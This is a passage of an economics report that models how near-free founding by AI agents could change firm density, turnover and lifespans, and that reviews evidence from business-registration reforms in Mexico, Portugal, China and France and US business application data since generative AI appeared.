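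The second analysis sorted the groups into 641 clusters with similar users to see how groups affected one another. It predicted each group's size from the sizes of all the groups in its cluster the week before. In 524 of the clusters, or 82 percent, growth in one group was, on balance, followed by growth in the others. Eleven groups for people dealing with mental illness, addiction or abuse mostly helped one another, while three groups about real estate competed. Including these links in the model improved its predictions by about a tenth on one measure of error but only a quarter of one percent on another.

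The same groups can show a crowding curve overall and still mostly help their closest neighbors. TeBlunthuis and Hill suggest that the state of the platform could explain why the earlier studies disagreed. Wikia was young and growing, and new wikis needed people who knew how to run one. Usenet was shrinking, so its groups were competing for the remaining members.

The Reddit results come from groups that survived. The first analysis included only the largest groups and the second excluded groups with less than three years of activity, so we can learn little from either about the thousands of groups abandoned within a week. Groups that harm each other are less likely to last, which would make cooperation look more common among the ones that remain. TeBlunthuis and Hill also measured growth instead of foundings.

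Overlap matters among ordinary businesses too. Manhattan hotels competed hardest with hotels of similar size, price and location. In Toronto, day-care centers failed more often when other centers took children of the same ages, and less often when the others took different ages. Firms copied from one template would tend to overlap almost completely, since they would offer the same service to the same customers. They could also share know-how better than wikis can, because an owner can pass one firm's discovery to every copy at once. Whether the copies help or hurt one another would depend mostly on whether the owner sends them to different markets.

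## What near-free founding does to the model

In the density-dependence model, cheaper founding raises φ, the part of the founding rate that doesn't depend on density. In the example below, a hundredfold rise in φ only about triples the number of firms, and most of the extra foundings replace firms that die sooner.

### A hundredfold rise in φ

Take a population with these invented curves, where N is density and both rates are per year:

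λ = φ · √N · exp(−0.00001N²)

μ = 0.1 · exp(0.00001N²)

The founding curve is the earlier one with a = 0.5 and b = 0.00001. The mortality curve leaves out the early stage in which legitimation lowers the mortality rate, because that stage matters little once a market is crowded. A firm with almost no competitors has a mortality rate of 0.1, and crowding raises it.

The population settles where foundings equal deaths, so λ = μN. Rearranging gives

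φ = 0.1 · √N · exp(0.00002N²)

This equation can't be rearranged into a simple formula for N, but you can find N quickly by trial and error. If φ is 2, N is about 154 firms, because √154 is 12.4, the exponential is 1.61, and a tenth of their product is about 2.

| φ | Density | Foundings a year | Mortality rate | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 154 | 20 | 0.13 | 7.9 years |
| 20 | 345 | 113 | 0.33 | 3.0 years |
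| 200 | 475 | 455 | 0.96 | 1.0 year |
| 2,000 | 580 | 1,671 | 2.88 | 4 months |

Raising φ from 2 to 200 triples density, multiplies foundings by 23 and cuts firms' average life from about eight years to one. Average life is 1 divided by the annual mortality rate, so the rate exceeds 1 when firms last less than a year on average.

Density rises so little because N appears in an exponent. Each extra firm discourages founders and endangers existing firms more than the last one did, and φ has to increase enough to offset both effects. To double density again, from 475 to 950, φ would have to reach about 213 million.

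Foundings surge to nearly 2,000 a year just after φ jumps to 200, when there are still only 154 firms. The population passes 450 firms in about four months, and foundings then fall back toward 455 a year. An estimate of the long-run founding rate based on the first few weeks would be more than four times too high.

These values are illustrative. The theory doesn't imply that a hundredfold fall in the cost of founding would raise φ a hundredfold, since most people don't want to own a bookkeeping firm, however little it costs to start one. Data from countries that have made registration cheaper are better evidence of how strongly founders respond.

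### Founders who don't mind a crowd

Crowding probably deters founders less when founding is nearly free, but the example assumes the effect is unchanged. Carroll describes how intense competition makes entrepreneurs wary, as well as the gatekeepers who control capital and information. But someone who launches a firm from a template for the price of a filing fee needs few gatekeepers and loses little if the firm fails.

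Suppose founders ignore crowding, so that the founding rate is 200·√N, while crowding still causes firms to fail as before. The population then settles at about 660 firms instead of 475. Foundings rise to more than 5,100 a year, and the average firm lasts about seven weeks, so a firm that sold a one-year subscription would almost certainly close before the subscription ended.

Density is about 40 percent higher, but foundings are up elevenfold, so a count of firms would not show most of the difference, as with the two coffee-shop towns.

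### Smaller firms

Density can grow much more if each firm uses fewer resources. If an AI-run firm needs a tenth as many customers as an ordinary firm, ten AI-run firms crowd the market as much as one ordinary firm does. Because the formulas square N, b falls to a hundredth in both curves, from 0.00001 to 0.0000001.

With φ at 200, the population settles at about 4,145 firms, with about 2,310 foundings a year and an average firm lifespan of 1.8 years. If firms shrink but remain as expensive to found, with φ at 2, the population reaches only about 378, because so few firms start each year that ordinary deaths keep the population well below what the market could support.

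The 4,145 small firms use about as many resources as 415 of the old size, which is less than the 475 full-sized firms used. The number of firms has grown almost ninefold, but the business they share has not grown. A government could easily mistake such a rise in registered companies for economic growth.

### What could still run out

AI makes know-how cheap to copy, but Ide and Talamàs (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that using it still takes a person's time or a computer's processing power.

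In Ide and Talamàs's model, firms turn a fixed total supply of compute into AI agents, and the market sets the price of compute. A wave of new AI-run travel agencies would then raise costs for AI-run bookkeepers, even though the two don't compete for customers. Because they draw on the same compute, AI-run firms in unrelated trades might partly belong to one population. However, Ide and Talamàs assume that compute is abundant relative to human time, which makes people the bottleneck wherever people and AI work together. If the supply of compute keeps growing, firms will also crowd each other less than the model's fixed total implies.

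Customers' attention may become less scarce too. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) suggest that AI agents acting as personal shoppers could search with less effort than people do. An agent could compare 4,000 bookkeepers about as easily as 40. That would help small unknown firms, unless the agents favor certain marketplaces, a possibility Hadfield and Koh also raise. Firms missing from those marketplaces would be no easier to find than before.

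Customers' budgets are probably the firmest limit on the number of AI-run firms, because neither cheaper founding nor better search directly gives customers more to spend.

Firms also need money to keep going. Cabral (2011), in *Good Turnover and Bad Turnover*, tabulates World Bank surveys in which 58,088 businesses named their most serious obstacle. Access to finance came first, at 16 percent, followed by electricity at 14 percent. Most of those businesses presumably had staff and premises to pay for. An AI-run firm may need much less money, but it still has a monthly compute bill, and a lender has little basis for judging a borrower that is six weeks old and owns nothing.

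### Ten thousand firms, one owner

The √N in the founding formula treats every firm as equally persuasive. That made sense for the populations ecologists studied. Carroll observes that many industries, including telephones, newspapers, cars and credit unions, looked like social movements in their early years, with people devoted to a cause or a vision of a better future. One owner creating 10,000 copies of a firm would not involve such a movement.

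Legitimation might therefore depend on the number of independent owners, while competition still depends on the number of firms. The study of European carmakers already used separate counts for the two, though it separated them by geography. With O for the number of independent owners, the rate at which new owners enter becomes

λ = φ · √O · exp(−bN²)

If one person owns 300 of 400 firms and the other 100 have separate owners, N is 400 but O is only 101, and legitimation is half as strong as it would be if every firm had its own owner. With φ at 2 and b at 0.00001, about four independent firms would start each year, not the eight that a researcher who ignored ownership would predict.

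Counting owners instead of firms probably goes too far, though. Customers rarely know who owns a firm, so a shopkeeper who meets three AI-run bookkeepers in a month may conclude that such firms are now normal, even if one person owns all three. Banks and officials are more likely to notice the common owner. A sensible study would include both counts and estimate how much each matters.

It is safer to count every firm that can fail independently, and to record its owner and template, than to tidy the count by leaving out very small firms. Carroll warns against leaving them out, based on his work on the American car industry, where he and Hannan found 2,149 producers and over 3,000 other attempts that failed. Excluding anyone who made fewer than ten cars a year would have dropped Buick, Olds and Packard, because their early output was tiny.

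Mass launches could also discredit AI-run firms as a category. The early publicity around Polsia, which sells an AI "co-founder" meant to build and run a business for each customer, gives some reason for concern. Garfinkle (2026), in *The one-person unicorn*, reports the founder's claim that Polsia has a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) of $4.5 million and that he is its only employee, but she is skeptical of AI startups' revenue figures generally. The founder later said in The Next New Thing's *This guy says his agent-run company has a $10MM run rate* that about half of customers leave in their first month, many of them having signed up just to look around. In Mixergy's *Is Polsia a $250M Scam?*, an interviewer put online skeptics' charges to him.

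The makers of Thomas, an AI agent that founds its own companies, go further in their profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator. They write that selling people the dream of autonomous companies can be profitable even if the companies never make money. They are promoting a rival approach, and none of this measures public opinion. But their complaint is about a whole way of doing business, so even an honest founder of an AI-run firm might have to answer it.

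Carroll notes that a kind of organization rarely loses acceptance quickly once it has won it, so car makers and brewers can survive a few scandals. AI-run firms are still at the stage where, in the model, each new firm does the most to help the next. If early launches put people off instead, the coefficient *a* would be negative, and each AI-run firm would make the next one harder to found from the start.

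### The same question in economics

Economists have a model of cheap entry that doesn't involve legitimation. Hopenhayn (1992), in *Entry, Exit, and Firm Dynamics in Long Run Equilibrium*, describes an industry in which firms differ in productivity and each firm's productivity changes unpredictably over time. A new firm pays an unrecoverable entry cost before learning how productive it is. Every firm also pays a fixed cost each period, and it closes when its productivity drops so low that its expected future profits no longer justify staying.

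People keep founding firms until a new firm's expected value equals the cost of entry. If entry costs $100,000, they stop when that value falls to $100,000, and if it costs $1,000, they continue until it falls to $1,000. The extra firms push down the industry's prices, and firms that could survive at the old prices have to close. Lower entry costs therefore increase turnover, shorten firms' lives and make it harder for firms to survive.

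This agrees with the ecological example on the direction of change, which is reassuring because the two models have so little in common. Hopenhayn reports that over 40 percent of manufacturing firms disappear within five years. In the example, 47 percent do when φ is 2, so the starting point is fairly realistic, and 99 percent do when φ is 200.

The models give different results for a growing market. In Hopenhayn's model, if the price of inputs such as labor stays fixed, higher demand increases the number of firms but doesn't change turnover. In the ecological example, making room for ten times as many firms raised the average firm's life from 1.0 to 1.8 years. The results differ because legitimation in the ecological model raises foundings in proportion to √N, where N is the number of firms. When N rises tenfold, legitimation raises foundings only about threefold, so there are fewer foundings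 per existing firm.

Hopenhayn's result also depends on AI lowering only the cost of entry, but AI may lower the cost of staying open as well. Without a fixed cost, no firm in his model would have a reason to close. Under one of his assumptions about profits, lower fixed costs also let less productive firms survive, which slows turnover. An AI-run firm with no staff and no lease could sit idle for years, paying £50 for an annual filing. Lower entry costs raise turnover while lower fixed costs reduce it, and it isn't obvious which effect will be stronger.

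He also assumes that the cost of entry stays the same however many firms enter. In a footnote he points out that if it rose with the number of entrants, higher demand would lengthen firms' lives and reduce turnover. The cost of getting noticed could rise in this way, because when thousands of new firms bid for the same advertisements, launching a firm is no longer nearly free.

Comparisons between countries don't clearly support the prediction that easy entry means high turnover. Cabral compares Singapore, ranked first by the World Bank for ease of doing business, with Uzbekistan, ranked 166th. New firms made up 19.4 percent of all firms in Singapore and 18.2 percent in Uzbekistan. Among about 33,600 firms in many countries, those in places where starting a business cost more were very slightly younger, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Cabral suspects some factor missing from his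 data explains this.

He argues that two processes can produce the same turnover. In Singapore, better firms mostly replace worse ones. In Uzbekistan, more viable firms fail because they can't get credit or because something else stops them from operating. He calls the first "good" turnover and the second "bad", but this is his interpretation of the figures, since he did not observe why particular firms closed. Either process could produce the one-year lives in the example. If good AI-run firms die because no bank will lend to them, fast replacement will do little to improve the population.

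### Why found many firms at all?

Economists have long asked why one giant firm doesn't produce everything, and their answers mostly come down to the difficulty of managing people. Managers can't pass on everything they know, and employees may slack off when nobody is watching. Hadfield and Koh argue that these limits seem to apply to humans but not to AI, because agents can exchange information almost instantly and their designers can try to build in a willingness to work. If so, AI firms might grow much larger than human ones, which would undercut the whole example.

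They see two ways such a firm could keep growing. Its agents generate data that improves them as they work, and the firm can pass each improvement to every copy, so its costs per unit fall as it expands. Its agents may also carry skills from one industry into another. In a model by Koh and two colleagues, as the cost of holding different skills together falls, the economy eventually shifts suddenly from many specialized firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. An owner with a good template would then open a new department instead of founding a new firm.

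The argument is plausible but incomplete. Firm size depends on the cost of coordinating work inside a firm compared with buying it from outside, and AI could lower both costs. Hadfield and Koh themselves expect agents to make market transactions much easier. Polsia's founder buys legal work from a law firm and infrastructure from another company, and he told Garfinkle that he has no current plans for direct employees. Polsia is only one company, but its cheap AI labor goes along with more buying from outside.

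Owners may also keep ventures separate even when running them together would be cheaper. A separate company can limit how much one failed experiment costs the others, is easier to sell, and can take on its own investors. Separation protects less against mistakes in the template. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies of one agent are likely to make the same errors, whether they work in the same firm or in different ones. One bad update could cause three hundred legally separate firms to fail in the same week, but the model treats their deaths as unconnected.

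The two forecasts may also apply to different layers of the market. A few large companies could supply the models, compute and templates, while thousands of small firms use them to serve customers. The number of firms would then be high even though most of the profit went to the suppliers.

How far φ rises depends on whether owners start new firms or add branches to existing ones. If they turned nine out of every ten potential new firms into branches, φ would reach 20 instead of 200. At φ = 20, the table gives 345 firms, with 113 foundings a year and an average life of three years. Even 345 is too high, because the formula counts only firms, and the branches would take customers too.

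## What cheaper business registration did to entry and firm quality

Several governments have made registering a company much faster and cheaper without changing most other founding costs. Economists treat these reforms as natural experiments, comparing places or industries that had the easier procedure with similar ones that didn't. The estimated increase in foundings ranges from about 5 percent in Mexico to 25 percent in southern China. The quality of the extra firms depended largely on what had previously stopped their founders from starting them.

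### Entry rules in 85 countries

Djankov, La Porta and colleagues (2002), in *The Regulation of Entry*, recorded what a founder officially had to do in 1999 to open a simple company in the largest city of each of 85 countries. They counted procedures, meaning separate dealings with outsiders such as registries, notaries and auditors, and added up the official time and cost. In Bulgaria, for example, getting a certificate from the registry and then paying for it at a bank counted as two procedures.

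The average country required about 10 procedures, 47 business days and costs equal to 47 percent of a year's income per person to register a business. Canada required two procedures and two days, while the Dominican Republic required 21 procedures and more than four and a half years' income per person. These figures are for founders who pay no bribes and find no shortcuts. In Georgia the official route took 69 business days and cost $375, but a founder could pay an advisory firm $610 and finish in three days.

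Djankov and colleagues found no sign that countries with more entry procedures had better products, less pollution or better health. Those benefits would be expected if the rules screened out bad firms, as their defenders usually argue. Countries with heavier rules had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, and more democratic governments had lighter rules at the same income level. The researchers concluded that entry rules mostly benefit the officials who can charge for permission.

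Because that comparison is between countries, it can't show what happens when one country changes its rules. Branstetter, Lima and colleagues point out in *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation* that countries with heavy entry rules also tend to have worse government in other respects. Even if a country cut its paperwork, corrupt courts or a lack of credit could still keep founders away.

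### How many more firms

In 2002 Mexico's federal government began helping municipalities open one-stop registration offices, which cut local paperwork for a small firm from about 30 days to at most two. Only industries with little health or environmental risk qualified, so a drugstore could use the new office but a bar could not. *Entry regulation and business start-ups* (Kaplan, Piedra and Seira, 2011) compares foundings in eligible and ineligible industries in the same municipality, and tests whether the gap widened more after an office opened than it did in places that had not yet adopted the program. Eligible industries gained about 5 percent more new firms a month, but most of the gain came in the first 15 months, possibly because the reform drew on a limited stock of people who were almost ready to register, which then ran out.

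Bruhn (2011), in *License to Sell*, used household surveys to study the same program and also found a 5 percent increase. But she measured the increase in the number of existing registered businesses, while Kaplan and colleagues measured the increase in the monthly flow of new ones, so her estimate implies far more firms. They calculate that it implies 251 extra firms per municipality every quarter, compared with 9 to 15 in their own estimate. They also calculate that, if her estimate held through July 2006, the reform would have caused 79,818 registrations in places where the program registered only 75,168 firms in total.

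Kaplan and colleagues suspect that the survey counted almost any business with a name as registered, and that an economic slowdown in the United States had pushed laid-off Mexican workers into opening small stands. Their objection to the size of Bruhn's estimate is convincing, although the extension to 2006 assumes that the effect stayed constant. Their own figure is also incomplete, because it counts only firms that had registered an employee with social security. They put the effect at up to 6.8 percent if firms registered only with the tax authority responded in the same way.

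Portugal made larger cuts to the time and cost of registration. Before 2005 a founder there completed 11 procedures and 20 forms, waited 54 to 78 days and paid almost €2,000. At the new "on the spot firm" shops, registration took about an hour and cost €360. The government opened the shops county by county as resources allowed, reaching 144 of the country's 308 counties by the end of 2009. Branstetter and colleagues compared foundings in the same county in the months just before and after a shop opened. Foundings rose by about 17 percent, and jobs in new firms by about 22 percent. They found no unusual trend in the months before a shop opened, which makes it less likely that the government had chosen counties where business was already picking up.

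China also removed its minimum for registered capital, the sum that owners commit to a company and record with the authorities. Previously, a company with one shareholder needed at least ¥100,000 (about $15,000), and owners had to deposit their capital in a bank during an official check that sometimes took months. Depending on their industry, they also needed certificates from a list of 121. The reform cut the list to 13 and allowed several firms to share an address.

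Cities in Guangdong province adopted these changes at different times between 2012 and March 2014, when the rest of the country followed. Barwick, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Entry Deregulation, Market Turnover, and Efficiency*, compared foundings of manufacturing firms within the same city and year, before and after the change. Foundings rose by about 25 percent and were still higher at the end of 2016. Because some of the new companies could have been shells, which exist only on paper, Barwick and colleagues repeated the count with only the firms that had filed an annual report, and again with only those that had reported some capital. The estimates were slightly higher.

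The Portuguese result roughly indicates how much cheaper filing might raise φ in the founding formula. The fee fell to less than a fifth of its old level and foundings rose by 17 percent, before the extra firms had much time to crowd the market. A hundredfold fall in the fee equals about 2.7 such cuts. If each had the same effect, foundings would rise by about 50 percent. In the invented example with 154 firms, that would bring the population to about 197, far below the 475 that a hundredfold rise in φ produced. This probably overstates the effect of the fee, since the Portuguese reform also saved founders weeks of waiting. But AI agents may cut several founding costs at once, and we can't infer the combined effect from a change in one of them.

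### Were the extra firms worse?

In Portugal, the increase in new firms came mainly from firms with two to five employees in farming, construction and retail, with no clear rise in high-technology industries. The additional founders were older, less educated and more often women than other founders. About 83 percent of firms founded in the year before a registration shop opened survived for two years. Firms founded after it opened were about four percentage points less likely to survive that long.

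The four-point drop in two-year survival is an average over all the new firms, most of which would have started anyway. If those firms survived as often as before, the extra firms must account for the whole decline. They made up about 17 of every 117 new firms, so their two-year survival rate would have been about 55 percent, or about 63 percent under Branstetter and colleagues' alternative estimate of a three-point drop. Both estimates of the drop are imprecise, and some of the decline may come from tougher competition. Founders' lower schooling doesn't explain the decline, because the estimate barely changed when Branstetter and colleagues allowed for founders' education, age and experience.

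Their model shows why a lower fee should bring in weaker firms. People differ in business ability, and anyone who starts a firm gives up a wage. Let A be the amount by which a founder expects the firm's yearly earnings to exceed that wage. Luck can add or subtract up to u euros a year, with every amount in between equally likely. The founder learns how lucky the firm is during the first year and can close it and go back to a job in the second. Starting is worthwhile if

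A + (A + u)² / 4u ≥ F

where F is the cost of entry. The first term is the expected gain in the first year. The second is the value of being able to continue if things go well and quit if they don't.

Suppose u is €20,000, an invented figure. When F is €2,000, people will start firms they expect to earn up to about €2,030 a year less than a job, because the firm might do much better. When F falls to €360, they will accept an expected shortfall of up to about €3,180. The least promising founder's chance of continuing into the second year, (A + u)/2u, then falls from 45 percent to 42 percent. More able people were already founding firms at the old price, so nearly everyone the lower price attracts is a weaker prospect.

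The evidence from Mexico is harder to interpret because studies disagree about who registered. The closure rate of new firms in eligible industries was about 20 percent lower after the reform. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that many of these firms had already been running for years without registering, and older firms close less often. But Bruhn found that people who already owned unregistered businesses were no more likely to register them, and that the increase in registrations came from former employees.

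In Guangdong the new firms were smaller, with average revenue about 18 percent lower than that of earlier entrants, and their founders were younger and had slightly less schooling. But the new firms were 1.1 percent more productive. Barwick and colleagues describe three forces behind that small net gain. Weaker screening lets in some bad firms, tougher competition discourages others from entering, and ending the capital requirement lets in capable people who didn't have the money.

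To isolate competition, they looked at firms founded shortly before the reform, which had passed the old screening but then faced the more crowded market. Those firms were 0.7 percent more productive than earlier entrants, so competition could account for well over half of the gain. The evidence that financial constraints mattered is more scattered. Founders became less likely to borrow from friends or relatives, and entrants' productivity rose more in counties with few bank branches. Productivity fell among entrants with more than about ¥540,000 of capital, which had been less constrained by the old minimums.

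A 2001 reform in France lowered a different cost of starting a business, the income that unemployed founders lost if it failed. Before the reform, unemployed people who started a business lost their unemployment benefits, even if the business later collapsed. Afterwards they could keep their claim for up to three years, and the state made up the difference if the business earned less than the benefit. In *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity*, Hombert, Schoar and colleagues (2020) compared industries by how many of their new firms had been sole proprietorships, the form that unemployed founders usually chose. By this measure, taxi driving was highly exposed to the reform, unlike film production. Firm creation rose by 12 to 14 percentage points more in the most exposed quarter of industries than in the least exposed.

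Quality did not fall on any measure in the study. The new firms started smaller, but they survived, grew and hired about as often as earlier ones. About a quarter of new firms took on an employee within two years, and the data rule out a drop of more than 2.5 percentage points in that share in the exposed industries. The new founders had similar schooling to earlier ones, and their expectations for growth were, if anything, slightly higher.

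Hombert and colleagues explain the result with a model in which quality depends on how much potential founders differ in talent. If they differ widely, the next people to enter are much worse than those already in business, so easier entry brings in few firms and lowers the average. If they are similar, easier entry brings in many firms that are nearly as good, which then take customers and workers from existing ones. The French data look like the second case. The type of help mattered too, because insurance against failure helps people who have a real chance of success but can't afford the risk. It does nothing for those certain to succeed or certain to earn less than the benefit.

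So the Portuguese fee had mostly deterred people with little to gain, while the Chinese capital rule and the old French benefit rule had also stopped capable people who were short of money or afraid of losing it. Lowering such barriers reduces average firm quality much more when they screened founders by ability than when they screened them by wealth or willingness to take risks.

### What happened to existing firms

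Barwick and colleagues counted a firm as closed when it stopped filing annual reports, which about 5.7 percent of Guangdong's manufacturing firms had done each year. The reform raised that rate by 8.7 percent, or about half a percentage point. The rate rose by a similar amount when they left out every firm founded after the reform, so newcomers failing quickly can't be the whole explanation. The firms that closed were also larger and 2.6 percent more productive than those that had closed before, as Hopenhayn's model predicts.

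The invented curves from the ecological example give similar numbers. Raising φ by 25 percent there eventually increases foundings by about 24 percent, mortality by 8 percent and density by 15 percent. The match is partly luck, since nobody fitted the curves to Chinese data and the number of manufacturers in Guangdong was already growing fast before the reform. Still, it suggests that the example doesn't exaggerate how much cheap founding adds to foundings or deaths, at least for small changes.

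Small firms seem to bear most of the pressure. In France, employment at existing firms with five or fewer workers fell by 2.6 percentage points in the exposed industries, canceling almost all the jobs the new firms created. Larger firms showed no such loss. But workers at the new firms each produced about €7,000 more a year than workers at the shrinking firms. In Mexico, Bruhn estimated that existing businesses lost 3 percent of their income. Kaplan and colleagues doubt that such a small program could have caused this loss, and again suspect the slowdown.

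Big companies may even gain from easier entry. Su, Xu and Zeng (2026), in *How does entry deregulation affect employment*, studied a later Chinese reform that simplified pre-approvals between 2016 and 2018. The reform made employment grow faster at publicly listed companies, partly because they invested more.

### China brings back a deadline

After the 2014 reform, Chinese shareholders could choose how much capital to declare and when to pay it in. A founder could register a company with ¥10 million of capital, deposit nothing and promise to pay decades later. Anyone who looked up the company would see ¥10 million of registered capital.

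In December 2023 lawmakers reversed part of this. Bloomberg Law's *China Revises Company Law to Tighten Capital Contribution Rules* (2023) reported that shareholders must now pay the declared amount within five years, a change meant to close loopholes in corporate governance and prevent financial risks. The law took effect on 1 July 2024. An older version had allowed only two years, according to JD Supra. China Justice Observer explains that founders of joint stock companies, which issue shares, must pay in full before the company exists.

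The International Bar Association's *The changes in the registered capital system under the new Company Law* says that the transition period for existing companies ends on 30 June 2027, and that a limited liability company will comply if it pays all its registered capital by 30 June 2032.

The reversal is compatible with the productivity gains in Guangdong. Barwick and colleagues studied manufacturers, which usually need a physical site, in the first few years after founding became easier. Lawmakers were worried about companies of every kind whose stated capital might never be paid in.

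The new deadline does little to discourage mass founding. It applies to whatever amount the shareholders declare, so an owner who launches 300 limited companies with ¥100 of capital each owes ¥30,000 in total. A firm that lasts six weeks would also close long before the five years were up, although its creditors might demand the money sooner. The rule most discourages founders who declare large sums to look financially sound.

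### From human founders to AI agents

Lower filing costs on their own produce a modest number of extra firms, mostly small ones. Branstetter and colleagues estimate that if every Portuguese county had opened a registration shop, the country would have gained about 4,500 firms and 17,500 jobs in two years, when more than 400,000 people were unemployed. In a survey of very small Mexican businesses reported by Kaplan and colleagues, 49.4 percent of owners named a lack of customers or strong competition as their main obstacle, and only 1 percent named the authorities. Although the survey leaves out people who gave up before opening, it suggests that a wave of AI-run firms would have to come from AI reducing other costs, especially where the registration fee is already as low as Britain's.

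The results for human founders depend on each founder giving up a wage, which they still do when registration is free. In the Portuguese model, cutting the registration cost F from €360 to zero lowers the least promising founder's expected gain only from about −€3,180 to −€3,430, so few extra people start firms. But an owner whose agents do all the work can keep a job, so the firm only has to make a profit to be worth starting. People with good salaries, who would never have quit to open a shop, can then start firms too.

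In the model, each person also has only one firm. An owner with AI agents could start fifty, watch them for a month and close the 45 that did worst. The owner would then have the option to quit every month, rather than once in a lifetime as in the model. That makes long shots worth trying, so the survival rates of human-run firms could be a poor guide to how these firms would fare, even if the ideas were no worse. The explanation for why the Mexican gains faded, that a limited stock of people ready to register ran out, would also apply less, because a few owners could keep launching firms for as long as the compute and fees were worth paying for.

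Hombert and colleagues' model may apply better to AI-run firms, with templates taking the place of founders' talent. If most of these firms start from a handful of good templates, they will differ little in ability. The model then implies many new firms, little loss of quality and heavy pressure on existing firms. If founders write their own instructions and most do it badly, quality should fall as it did in Portugal.

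These effects will be harder to measure for firms created by AI than they were for firms started by people. The Portuguese data cover only firms with at least one employee, and Kaplan and colleagues' data cover only firms with a registered employee, so a similar study would miss an AI-run firm with no staff. The Guangdong data include firms of every size, but the test for shells relied on real businesses being more likely than empty ones to file reports and declare capital. An AI agent could do both for an empty company at almost no cost.

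## Business formation since generative AI, and the first AI-run firms

Americans filed 501,609 business applications in October 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics Press Release*. The bureau expects 27,867 of them, about one in eighteen, to become businesses with employees within a year. Applications have risen since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and several studies attribute part of the rise to AI. Their estimates of AI's effect range from about 4 to 20 percent, similar to the effect of the registration reforms. AI agents also manage a few real businesses day to day, but people decided to start them.

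### What the Census Bureau counts

An application in these figures is a request for an Employer Identification Number, the tax number a business needs before it can hire anyone. Partnerships and corporations need one even without staff, and many self-employed people get one to open a business bank account. The count therefore includes both future employers and people with small side businesses.

To separate them, the bureau marks some applications as "high-propensity." These come from corporations, from applicants who plan to hire, or from trades such as restaurants where hiring is common. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026) gives the breakdown:

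| February 2026 | Number | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| All applications | 496,443 | 100% |
| High-propensity | 145,918 | 29% |
| With planned wages | 38,235 | 7.7% |
| Projected employers within one year | 28,994 | 5.8% |
| Projected employers within two years | 39,399 | 7.9% |

When the bureau published these figures, it knew which applicants had hired within a year only for those who applied by December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. For later applicants, it estimated the chance of hiring with a statistical model, which has to rely on how earlier applicants behaved. Someone who would have hired a bookkeeper in 2019 may now file the same application but use an AI agent instead. If many founders do that, the projections are too high. The employer figures also leave out people who run a business alone, though AI may help them most.

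### Where the 24 percent comes from

In July 2026, PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026) put US business applications in 2025 at 5.6 million, up 24 percent since ChatGPT's launch. Both numbers come from a research note by the trading firm Citadel Securities, which cites Census data. Figures in Williams (2026), from the US Small Business Administration's *Small Business Economic Bulletin*, confirm the total. Retail applications averaged 95,855 a month in 2025 and made up 20.5 percent of all applications, which implies 5.6 million for the year.

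The 24 percent figure depends heavily on the months compared. Sector figures from the economist Guillermo Gallacher add up to about 419,000 applications in October 2022 and 478,000 in March 2026, a rise of 14 percent. The bureau counted 578,926 in July 2026 and 13 percent fewer three months later. By Williams's numbers, applications in 2025 were only about 6 percent above the average for 2021 to 2024, because they were already high after the pandemic.

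Retail accounted for 65.3 percent of that last increase. Much of it may not reflect new firms, let alone AI. Axios' *Nasdaq sees AI behind solo founder boom* (2026) notes that tax changes pushed people who sell on sites like Etsy and eBay to register as businesses, and someone who registers after years of selling there hasn't started a new business. Marketplace's *New retail business applications are up, according to Census data* (2025) adds that some applicants may be existing companies changing their legal structure after the 2025 tax law, and that others may want extra income because of layoffs and tariffs.

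Retail applications are also erratic. They fell by 29.7 percent in February 2026, although the cost of founding a shop did not jump that month. That fall more than accounts for the month's drop in the national total. Since January 2026, the Census Bureau has excluded applications associated with internet sales from its high-propensity series.

Business applications from one-person firms rose by more than 20 percent from early 2025, while those from firms likely to hire stayed roughly flat, according to the Nasdaq analysis reported by Axios. Nearly half of the growth among one-person firms came from industries that use a lot of AI, such as technology, finance and professional services.

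### Sectors more and less exposed to AI

If AI caused the rise, applications should have grown most in the sectors where AI can do much of the work. In *Firm Entry and AI Exposure*, Gallacher (2026) tests this with an index of how closely AI's abilities match the jobs in each sector. A score of zero is roughly average.

| Sector | AI exposure | Change in applications, October 2022 to March 2026 |
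|---|---|---|
| Finance and insurance | 2.04 | +6.7% |
| Professional services | 1.71 | +45.8% |
| Information | 1.11 | +38.3% |
| Health care | 0.59 | +31.8% |
| Retail | −0.05 | +10.4% |
| Transportation and warehousing | −0.95 | −10.3% |
| Construction | −1.10 | +7.1% |
| Agriculture | −2.00 | −17.0% |

Across all 19 sectors, one extra point of exposure went with about 15 percentage points more growth, though finance is a clear exception. The gap between exposed and unexposed sectors appeared briefly in early 2023, faded, returned in spring 2024 and kept widening. Gallacher notes that the second rise coincided with the arrival of AI systems that could do several steps of a task by themselves.

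Applications that state planned wages fell overall during the same period. On Gallacher's fitted line, they fell 28 percent in a sector of average exposure and about 5 percent in finance, the most exposed sector. More exposed sectors did better than others, mostly through smaller declines in applications rather than growth.

Remote work is the biggest problem for this comparison. The sectors where AI can do a lot are nearly all sectors where people can work from home, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.91. When Gallacher includes both in a comparison of 82 narrower sectors, the remote-work effect stays strong and the AI effect disappears, even turning slightly negative. Gallacher argues that work people can do at home is almost by definition work AI can help with, so remote work isn't a separate cause. This is not very convincing, because the pandemic made remote work common more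 than two years before ChatGPT, and a founder who works from home saves on rent with or without AI. The sector figures can't separate the two effects.

### AI against the other explanations

*Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) is the most thorough study so far. It measures an industry's exposure to generative AI by taking the tasks people ask the AI model Claude to do and matching them to occupations, then to industries. After generative AI spread, business applications rose 3.8 percent more in industries with above-median exposure than in those below the median. In a business directory with much narrower industry categories, the more exposed industries had over 20 percent more new firms between 2020 and 2024.

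They also tested whether pandemic recovery or layoffs could explain the result. Dropping 2020 from the data made the result slightly stronger, whereas a recovery from the pandemic should have weakened it. Letting industries with many pandemic closures follow their own trends did not change it. Founders in exposed industries had become more likely to come from fast-growing companies but no more likely to come from shrinking ones, as they would have been if layoffs had pushed them into founding firms. They also took no larger pay cuts.

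The layoff test covers only founders with LinkedIn profiles, matched to about a third of startups in a database of innovative companies. It would exclude a laid-off office worker who starts selling on eBay. For venture-style startups, though, the evidence favors the view that people found them to pursue an opportunity rather than out of desperation.

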